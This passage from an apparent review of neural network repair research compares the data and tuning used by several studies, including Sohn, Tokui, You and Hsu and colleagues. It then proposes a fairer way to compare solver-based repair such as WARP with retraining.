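| Sohn and colleagues | Five failures and 200 correct inputs | The same inputs |
| Tokui and colleagues | The training set, plus failures and some correct inputs from a repair set | The repair set, and for NeuRecover also an earlier version of the network |
| You and colleagues | The training set or a repair set, depending on the method | The training set or a repair set, depending on the method |
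| Hsu and colleagues | Inputs to fix and inputs to keep | The same inputs |

The comparisons were less even in tuning than in data. You et al. generally used each method's published settings, but they mention searching over settings when they adapted retraining methods to new datasets. Sohn et al. stopped retraining when accuracy on the test set began to fall, so retraining used information from the same data they evaluated it on.

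Hsu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair comparison of solver-based repair and retraining. Still, WARP's better generalization and usually lower ordinary accuracy could result from settings that fix more inputs but also break more, rather than from the method itself. To check this, an experimenter could give each method the same number of tuning runs, set a common limit on broken validation inputs, and compare how many unseen errors each corrects within that limit.
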